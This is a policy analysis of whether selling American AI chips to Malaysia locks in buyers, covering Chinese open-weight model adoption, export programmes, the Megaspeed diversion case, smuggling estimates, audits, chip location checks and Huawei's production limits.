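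Selling chips may even favour Chinese models. The best American models, such as Claude and GPT, are closed, so their developers keep the weights and sell access. Someone who owns a few thousand chips in Johor cannot download these models but can download open-weight ones, and AI Frontiers notes that most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Many companies and governments also prefer open models because they can adapt them and keep their data private. So the more of its AI computing a country does on its own chips, the more likely it is to choose a Chinese model, unless American companies offer equally good open models.

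### Chinese models in 2026

Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Qwen, a Chinese model, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The Emirates are among the keenest buyers of American chips, but their government-backed hardware deals did not prevent a leading local model from starting with Chinese weights.

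Broader figures come from the model-routing service OpenRouter. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. In the week to November 22, 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion of those tokens. That is 53% of the total, not counting Chinese models outside the top nine. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion, or 9%.

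Chinese companies are strongest in open models. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary, OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found in a year's traffic that seven of the ten leading developers of open-weight models were Chinese, and that they accounted for 83% of the tokens such models processed.

Token counts exaggerate the Chinese lead in some ways. AI agents reread their instructions and earlier work many times, so their average request in October contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but accounted for 54% of the spending.

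American models do better when users pay more. Software implementation was the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending in that category, more than twice the 10.1% that went to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its nearest Chinese rival. The figures come from 陈 (2026), *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, an article on a site run by the Chinese state, which had little reason to play down China's lead. OpenRouter's data cover only part of the market, leaving out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic.

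OpenRouter's token counts also don't show which chips ran the models. Some of the Chinese models ran on Nvidia hardware in the West, and others may have run on Huawei's in China. But in about two years, Chinese models went from almost nothing to more than half of the traffic on this large international platform, while Nvidia remained by far the biggest supplier of AI chips. If buying American chips led customers to use American models, the American share of model use should have moved with the American share of chip sales.

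### Selling more than chips

Several proposals try to get buyers of American chips to use American models too, by having American companies supply more than the hardware. The proposals differ mainly in who owns the chips and who decides what runs on them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who chooses the models | What the customer has left if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | The customer | The customer | Working chips, but no new ones |
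| Data centre abroad run by an American AI developer | Varies with the contract | Mostly the developer | Perhaps the building and chips, but not the developer's models |
| American cloud service | The cloud company | The customer, from what the cloud company allows | Its own code and data |

As the customer moves down the table, it loses more from a withdrawal. This gives the United States more influence over the customer and the customer more reason to be careful.

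### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump's Executive Order 14320, signed on July 23, 2025, set up a programme to promote "full-stack" exports. Groups of companies would offer packages of chips, models, applications and security. The government would back the packages it selected with loans, faster export licences and diplomatic support.

The programme started slowly. The Commerce Department asked industry for advice, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, replied in December 2025 with a paper it later updated lightly. IFP found that the department's request for proposals, due by October 21, 2025, was months late. Officials had also not decided whether an American-run cloud service would count as an export or whether the customer had to receive the hardware. No consortium could have won support at that stage, so the programme had produced no exports to test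 for lock-in.

Funding also limits the packages. The two federal agencies most likely to finance them can spend about $305 billion over six years on projects of every kind, or about $51 billion a year. IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. The Export-Import Bank, one of the two agencies, had signalled that it might put all its remaining $100 billion into energy and minerals.

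American companies were also doing well without the programme. By 2025 they accounted for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States and operated more than a quarter of those data centres. A subsidy could easily pay for a project that a company would have built anyway. IFP therefore wants the government to focus on contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Egypt. In November 2026 BIS put Brazil and Indonesia under its new restrictions, so one part of the Commerce Department could be promoting exports to companies there while another requires licences for them.

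IFP also recommends judging the programme by how much customers use the data centres and whether they renew their cloud contracts, rather than by announced investment. Renewals would be evidence of loyalty but, like repeat chip orders, would not prove lock-in.

### Data centres run by American developers

OpenAI has gone furthest with country-level deals, in which an AI developer works directly with a foreign government or its companies. Anton Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* distinguishes these deals by scale. Stargate UAE would have enough chips for almost any purpose, including training. Stargate UK is much smaller, with computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, reserved for particular public-sector uses. Other deals mostly adapt existing software to local needs, and Leicht doubts that software alone would keep a customer for long.

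A developer can make such a deal hard to leave through a contract that requires the customer to run only that developer's models, or through hardware that suits those models best. Google's TPUs work especially well with Google's own models, and OpenAI's chip project with Broadcom could give it a similar advantage. A customer with a data centre full of such hardware could still run another company's model but might get much less work out of the chips.

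Leicht's main warning is that buyers lose more sovereignty the harder a deal is to leave. Many governments want a supply of AI that no foreign power can restrict, which they cannot get from a system that only one American company can maintain and update. IFP says the same of the whole export programme: "Most countries want American technology, but not American dependency."

A buyer that expects a contract to make changing supplier more expensive will want something in return. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that it will want to change supplier within five years, and a contract for one developer's models would add $100 million to the cost of leaving. The contract's expected cost to the government is $30 million, so it should ask for at least that much off the price. A government that values independence for its own sake may refuse the contract whatever discount the developer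 offers.

Leicht suggests that Washington let some developers keep their distance from the US government, since a country that distrusts the government might still buy from an American company. He also thinks that sending engineers can be more effective than constructing buildings. Chinese companies have sent staff to fit their software into local systems, which he says has deeply entrenched it across much of Southeast Asia. Such work is slow and expensive, and many governments do not yet know what they want AI to do. IFP cites a planned 1 GW data centre in Kenya, backed by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which has reportedly stalled.

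### Renting out computing power instead of selling chips

AI Frontiers prefers a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, under which foreign customers would rent chips in data centres in the United States or closely allied countries. American companies would earn a steady income instead of a single payment. They could check who their customers were, refuse Chinese ones and watch for very large training runs. Keeping the chips out of Malaysia would also prevent anyone from smuggling them from there.

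This would be a bad deal for Malaysia, which would pay for computing but lose the construction work, electricity sales and rent that now come with the chips. Some countries also require certain data to stay at home, and some companies need a nearby data centre for fast responses. IFP therefore includes American-run clouds inside the customer's country, which would address most of these objections while keeping the chips under American control.

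IFP considers cloud services harder to switch away from than purchased hardware, because customers come to rely on the databases, applications and other tools that the cloud company provides along with the chips. A Chinese competitor would have to replace all of these, but it could run its own software on chips that the customer owns. This argument is plausible for a bank that has rebuilt its systems on Microsoft's cloud, but less so for a start-up that only rents computing time to run Qwen and can move when its contract ends.

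Renting appeals to Washington because it keeps control, but that control is also the main drawback for customers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic withdrew the models for everybody because it could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough. Washington later reversed the order, but Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, argue that foreign governments and companies learned from it to see dependence on American AI as a risk. The Chinese company Z.ai released a new open model the next day, advertising that users could download it and run it anywhere. IFP recommends confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a chip processes it. This may reassure a government that fears spying, but it would not keep a service running after an order to stop.

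Microsoft and Google are already building clouds in Malaysia for commercial reasons. As these clouds grow and Chinese tenants face new limits, American companies may control more of the country's computing, but they, rather than Malaysian companies, would then decide which chips to buy.

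## How chips are diverted to China, and how many

When a Chinese company rents a chip in Johor, the chip stays there and its owner may one day replace it with another American one, but a chip smuggled to China is lost to the Malaysian market. Diversion therefore undermines the second step of the lock-in argument, which requires chips to stay in the country that bought them. Nobody knows exactly how many chips are smuggled, because smugglers hide what they do and courts have tested few of the allegations.

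### How a legal sale turns into smuggling

In a typical case, a company outside China orders servers from Nvidia, or from a server manufacturer that uses Nvidia's chips, and says it will use them in a data centre. The seller checks the buyer and ships the order. The buyer or an accomplice later sends the servers to China without the licence that US law requires, often under a false description, and brokers there find customers. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power.

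The seller has the best chance of noticing diversion, because it knows the size of the order and can ask where the buyer will install the chips. In a case involving Super Micro, an American server maker, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald notes that these would have needed more than 100 MW, when Thailand's total data-centre capacity is only a few hundred megawatts. In most of the alleged cases he describes, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business seemed to need. Nvidia may find such orders harder to spot when another manufacturer makes the sale.

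Customs officers can also catch diverted chips at a border, but a false declaration works unless someone opens the crate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand sales records and send agents to check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) observes that American chip controls assume somebody can verify how buyers use the chips and detect diversion through third countries. The controls provide no way to do either.

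### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, started in 2023. Crypto News Navigator, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. Bloomberg took the count from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records.

Megaspeed was unusual for a company of its size. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of its directors were based in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. None of this shows that Megaspeed smuggled anything, since a company that rents chips to Chinese customers could easily have Chinese lenders and directors.

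BIS inspected a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in late 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that some of the company's orders were still in boxes. This is ambiguous evidence, because the servers could have been waiting either for the building to be ready or to be shipped out of the country.

According to a November 2026 joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

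Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". It has not said how many were in the warehouses.

Other reporting makes the audit harder to rely on. According to Bloomberg findings relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Nvidia told the US government that its staff had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held none of Megaspeed's equipment. Nvidia would not comment. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed bought through other manufacturers was 50,000 too low. This undercount is separate from the audit's failure to find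 the same number of chips that Megaspeed had imported.

Part of the audit gap may have an innocent explanation. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. If these were still in a warehouse when Nvidia's staff visited the data centres, they would account for about 35% of the 50,000 chips.

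But that delivery came five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed. A server maker may have supplied the chips, or Megaspeed may have ordered them earlier. A spokesman said Commerce had since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but those would hardly explain a $787 million delivery.

Nvidia has also given different accounts of its break with Megaspeed. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. About nine months later its general counsel told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. In December 2026 Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after it seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed equipment,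 according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. In a December 2025 statement that it still stands by, it said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says it investigated the claims and "debunked" them. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full list of the chips' serial numbers and locations, open to government inspectors, would do more to settle whether Megaspeed smuggled chips than any of the statements so far.

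Later that month BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything that US export rules cover, and officials will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but the rule does not state that any chips reached China. One of the six, Apex, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted controlled chips. As of late November, no criminal charges against Megaspeed had become public.

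### The executive and the vetting

Nvidia quickly made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner, a public mark of approval, and later audited it on Washington's behalf. Nvidia was therefore checking a customer it had already endorsed. This is not evidence that chips went to China, but it is a good reason to have someone other than Nvidia check.

Some allegations concern Alice Huang more than Megaspeed. Two people who know her told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, through Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data centre in China linked to her had installed restricted Nvidia chips. It traced one rack of GB300s to the manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data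 center*). If the report is right, some of Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China, but the report doesn't show that they were among the 50,000.

### Other cases, and how far each has got

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to the joint statement. The cases below are at very different stages.

| Case | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
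|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips | Criminal investigation and Entity List; no public charges |
| Super Micro employees | About $2.5 billion of servers | Charged; a co-founder has pleaded not guilty |
| Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore | About 10,000 chips | Chief executive accused; has pleaded not guilty |
| Earthmade, a server business in California | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested on an indictment |
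| Hao Global | About 1,800 chips believed to have reached China | Guilty plea |
| Seizure at Malaysia's main airport | 30 servers, worth $12.2 million | Under investigation |

The largest diversion case involves Super Micro. Police arrested the company's co-founder in March 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers in the case went to China, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment traces only $510 million of them there, in April and May 2025.

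Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official Cloud Partners in Southeast Asia, so Nvidia had approved at least two companies that investigators later suspected. Singapore has since charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the Earthmade indictment alleges that the company sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore to China with false paperwork about who would use them. The servers contained gaming GPUs as well as Nvidia's data-centre chips.

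Hao Global is the only one of these cases in which a defendant has admitted guilt, and it began with a sale inside the United States. The buyer agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that the buyer had falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Because smugglers can also buy chips inside the United States, limiting sales to Malaysia would leave some routes open.

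The airport seizure took place on October 15, 2026, in a free trade zone. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another and had been declared as electric components. Malaysia's customs department declined to name either country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The department believes the same syndicate was behind five attempts, including one in June when officers seized 72 servers. If the servers were only passing through Malaysia, no Malaysian data centre had bought them, and the seizure is evidence about smuggling routes more than about what Malaysian buyers do with their chips.

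### Estimating the total

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI separately estimated the number that left legal channels and the number that Chinese brokers sold. The two estimates should roughly agree. To add up chips of different speeds, Epoch AI converted them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022.

For the first method, it listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. The second adjustment matters most. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents on the list really did reach China:

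| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 160,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million |

Nobody has measured what share of diverted chips investigators detect. Epoch AI used 25% as its middle value, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. Epoch AI's full model, which varies all these assumptions together, gave a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

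The second method multiplied the number of brokers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, though they had spoken to only some of them, and Epoch AI allowed for annual sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips each. After adding chips that bypass the brokers, Epoch AI arrived at a median of about 700,000. Combining the two methods, it estimated a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

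The first method depends heavily on two cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 89% of the computing power on the list of allegations, and neither case has reached a verdict. If Nvidia really did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the list's total computing power falls by 39%. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility, which is one reason the range is so wide.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI modelled the broker market partly on their work, and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, later based its own estimate on their figure. An error in the CNAS estimate of the broker market's size could therefore affect all three.

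Direct evidence shows that banned chips reach China, though in much smaller numbers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026. Semafor's *Nvidia repair work reveals China smuggling* (2025) relays a Reuters report that about a dozen companies in China offered to repair Nvidia chips banned from export to China. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth $13.4 million in total, less than 1% of the value of the chips missing from Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed. But C4ADS counted only chips named in public records, so its total is a poor guide to the full scale.

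### Is it almost half of China's computing power?

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power, but the smuggled part is much less certain than the rented part. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would be 24% of that total. Rented chips would have to add about 680,000 more to bring the share to 48%. That is plausible because ChinaTalk lists remote access as one of the two main sources of China's computing power, although the estimates may not cover the same dates.

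Smuggled chips alone would make up between 10% and 57% of ChinaTalk's total, depending on which end of Epoch AI's range is used. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* quoted Grunewald's similarly wide estimate for an earlier year, that smuggled American chips provided between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training models in 2024. "Almost half" is a reasonable central guess for smuggling and renting together, but the evidence would also fit a much lower or higher figure.

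Rented chips bring Malaysia's data centres income and may lead to repeat orders, while smuggled chips do neither. None of the estimates shows what share of the smuggled chips passed through Malaysia. Megaspeed is by far the largest Malaysian case in Epoch AI's list, so how serious Malaysia's diversion problem has been depends largely on what happened to Megaspeed's 50,000 chips.

### How many chips could have built a market

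In one scenario, Megaspeed diverted nothing, and in the other it diverted all 50,000 chips missing from the audit, about 37% of its imports. The first three rows below follow from the reported figures. The last two use invented shares to show how much the choice of tenants matters.

| | None diverted | 50,000 diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Chips left in Southeast Asia | 136,000 | 86,000 |
| Share of imports | 100% | 63% |
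| Value at the average import price | $4.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Chips used by non-Chinese customers, if they rent half | 68,000 | 43,000 |
| Chips used by non-Chinese customers, if they rent a tenth | 13,600 | 8,600 |

Diversion on this scale would have removed more than a third of the chips that could have supported a market in Southeast Asia. It might have removed an even larger share of the computing power, because Epoch AI believes most of the missing chips were from Nvidia's fast Blackwell generation.

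Who rents the chips matters even more. If non-Chinese customers rented a tenth of the chips instead of half, they would have 80% fewer, whether or not Megaspeed smuggled any. Megaspeed's known customers were Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so the bottom row may be closer to the truth. In that case, roughly 10,000 of the 136,000 chips would have helped people outside China build code and skills on American hardware.

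Megaspeed is also unlikely to become a loyal customer, whatever happened to its chips. It is on the Entity List, so it cannot replace them with American ones unless Washington makes an exception. Companies on the list also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant. Another operator could take over the space and buy Nvidia chips, but the repeat orders would come from regional demand for computing, not from any tie between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

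A smuggled chip may make its new owner in China dependent on CUDA, but that does nothing to tie Malaysia to American suppliers.

### Audits

An auditor can discover that 37% of the chips are missing by checking a small sample. If the auditor picks ten serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all ten are present is about 1% (0.63 to the tenth power). If only 1% of the chips were missing, the auditor would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a missing one.

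The calculation works only if the auditor has a complete list of the chips, chooses which to check without warning, and can open the boxes. According to Bloomberg, the count Nvidia gave Washington left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought from other manufacturers, so an audit based on that count could not have sampled them. Jensen Huang's account of the boxed equipment suggests that access was also a problem. Even a perfect audit shows only where the chips are on one day, which is why C4ADS wants companies to keep checking after the sale.

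Nvidia also has a conflict of interest when it audits its customers. Finding smuggling could lose it a large buyer, though this mattered less in 2026, when Nvidia had more orders than it could fill and could have sold Megaspeed's chips to someone else. It would also have embarrassed Nvidia, which had spent years denying that there was evidence of any smuggling. Nvidia has no police powers either, and a customer that refuses an inspection risks only its future supply. Inspections by BIS and local authorities avoid the conflict of interest and have legal authority.

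Those inspections are useful only if officials act on them. BIS opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but did not blacklist the company until November 2026. In the meantime, Megaspeed remained free to buy American hardware and kept importing chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months, but "commerce has the pen". Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since investigators often prefer not to alert a suspect.

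### Malaysia's permit rule

Since July 2025, anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia, or through it, has needed a permit. The rule lets Malaysian officers stop a shipment under Malaysian law, so they don't have to enforce American law. The October seizure shows that the rule can work, because officers could hold the servers for lacking a permit.

Customs has seized few chips so far. It took 102 servers in the June and October operations. If each held eight chips, a common design, the total was 816, or less than 2% of the number missing from Nvidia's audit. Seizures alone cannot show whether the figure is low because the rule deters smugglers, because smugglers use other routes, or because officers miss most shipments.

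The permit rule also applies only when chips leave Malaysia. The country does not require import licences, so officials have no complete list of chips to compare with the permits. They could build one from customs declarations and data-centre inspections, but that would mean more paperwork for law-abiding companies in an industry Malaysia has worked hard to attract.

Malaysian police have been investigating alleged chip diversion under the Strategic Trade Act since April 2025, with help from customs, the tax authority and the central bank. In November 2026, the home minister called the investigation very complex and announced no findings, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Malaysia is separately looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported the hardware it imported. On November 19, the deputy trade minister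 promised a wider review of whether chips had left the country and whether the shipments were legal, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

### Checking a chip's location

If regulators could verify a chip's location remotely, many of these inspections would be unnecessary. The simplest method is software that reports a chip's status, which Nvidia offers as an optional service. Customers control the software, so regulators cannot rely on it to catch dishonest ones.

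A stronger method checks a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server in Johor sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre takes about one millisecond to travel 100 km and back, so a reply within five milliseconds must have come from less than 500 km away, which would rule out China.

Network delays vary from one reply to the next, so the server has to tolerate slow answers and can't measure distance as precisely. Rajaraman and colleagues found in simulations that replies over ordinary 5G took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds, a spread that makes the distance uncertain by some 3,000 km. They propose building a radio into the same package as the chip and connecting it to a low-delay 5G service, which reduced the spread to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 km.

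They tested this only in simulation, with a single device on an otherwise idle network. The system would need new chips and a private 5G station at every approved data centre, so it could not locate chips that Nvidia has already sold. Some other hardware controls are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report how much computing they do would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. He argues that such hardware should be built to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no design can resist every attack.

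Buyers may object even if the technology works. In the 5G design, the chip stops computing unless it keeps receiving short-lived permissions from the verifier. A government that already worries about depending on Washington could see this as a foreign off-switch and prefer chips without one. A system that only reported the chip's location would be easier to accept, but regulators would have to recover a missing chip some other way.

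Location checks would also have no effect on remote access. Every chip that ByteDance rents in Johor would pass the check, because it is located there.

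## Whether Huawei could take the sales instead

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that countries such as Malaysia will turn to Huawei if Washington makes American chips hard to buy, and that China will then gain the lasting position that the United States could have had. Whether he is right depends on what customers do if they can't get Nvidia chips. They could buy from Huawei, but they could also wait, keep using older chips, rent computing time in another country or build a smaller data centre.

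Huawei can take a sale only if it has chips to spare, the chips can do the customer's work, and the customer will risk annoying the US government. These conditions would be much easier to meet for a government that wants a few thousand chips than for a commercial operator that wants tens of thousands.

### How many chips Huawei can make

McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that Huawei would make about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire wrote the analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and wants to keep the export controls, but these figures assume that Huawei does far better than most analysts expected. In a more moderate case, Huawei makes half as much, which is below 3% of Nvidia's output and falls to 1% by 2027.

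| Assumed production of AI chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, moderate case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the aggressive case for 2027, Huawei makes about 40% as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide only 2% as much computing power, so its average chip is about a twentieth as powerful as Nvidia's. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

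Even the moderate case may have been too high for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000.

One bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor that supply it with data. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, in 2025. It expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because the United States had restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. The dies were also a problem, because Huawei relies on Chinese factories for new ones, and their best process is one that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and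 2024.

Reports from 2026 suggest that production has improved, but they give no new total. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) says Huawei can now guarantee supplies of its newer Ascend 950DT, after struggling to make the 910C. In September, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) described the 950 line as still in limited production. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2026 as McGuire's aggressive case assumes, it would produce only about 8% as much computing power as Nvidia.

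Even with a small share of world production, Huawei could fill some orders. The table below compares three orders with the million chips that Huawei makes in McGuire's moderate case for 2026. The last row converts the 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported in November 2025 into Ascend 910Cs, using McGuire's ratio of five 910Cs to each of the best American chips.

| Order | Ascend chips | Share of Huawei's year |
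|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 bid in Egypt | 2,008 | 0.2% |
| Malaysia's withdrawn plan of May 2025 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| A replacement for one month of Megaspeed's GB300 imports | about 88,000 | 9% |

Huawei could fill either of the first two orders without much effect on its customers in China. But replacing one month's deliveries to one large Nvidia customer would take about a month of Huawei's entire output.

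McGuire doubts that China would send scarce chips abroad, and found no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. But McGuire also thought China was so short of chips that it would want any it could get, and that its refusal of Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Beijing later also held back most H200s. If Beijing is willing to leave its own AI companies short of chips to help Huawei, it might also let Huawei send a few thousand abroad.

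American chip sales to China could leave Huawei with more chips to export. McGuire warned that if Chinese companies received millions of H200s, China could spare its own chips for subsidised data centres abroad. McGuire assumed sales of three million H200s in 2026, but so few reached the mainland that they can't have freed many of Huawei's Ascend chips for export.

### What the chips can do

In late 2025 the best American chips had about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C. McGuire expects the gap to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027. According to Huawei's own plans, its two new chips for 2026, the 950PR and 950DT, will have a lower TPP than the 910C. Its first chip to beat the H200 will be the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. In 2025, data centres in Malaysia were already importing chips a generation newer than the H200.

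Ratings can also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. The 910C's rated total processing performance (TPP) is about 80% of that of Nvidia's H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well.

A customer might accept a slower chip if it were cheap enough. Megaspeed's GB300s had an average import value of about $45,000. If a GB300 has five times the rated computing power of a 910C, Huawei would have to sell the 910C for less than $9,000 to offer more computing power per dollar, and for even less to offset the extra electricity and floor space. Huawei makes up for its chips' lower speed by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system has 384 910Cs, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's comparable systems, and the customer has to power, cool and repair all of them.

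For running a finished model, TPP matters less than how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. A government that wants an open model to search its files or draft letters doesn't need the fastest chips, and a few hundred Ascends might work well enough. Training a leading model on Ascends is much harder, as DeepSeek found when it tried.

An operator in Johor that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips would also lose much of its appeal to Chinese tenants, who can already buy Ascends at home. Those tenants might still want a local data centre to serve customers in Southeast Asia, but Huawei could not sustain the part of Malaysia's data-centre boom that depends on Chinese companies training models offshore.

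### The American warning and the 3,000 units

In May 2025 the Trump administration warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, including the 910C, anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. American law can apply to a chip made abroad if American technology was used to design or make it. Washington was therefore claiming authority over a sale between China and Malaysia that involved no American company.

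Within days, Malaysia's deputy minister announced that the national AI system would include 3,000 Ascend units, and the government withdrew the statement within a day. The timing suggests that fear of Washington played a part. It is less clear that Huawei lost a firm order, because the government dropped the announcement so quickly that there may never have been a contract.

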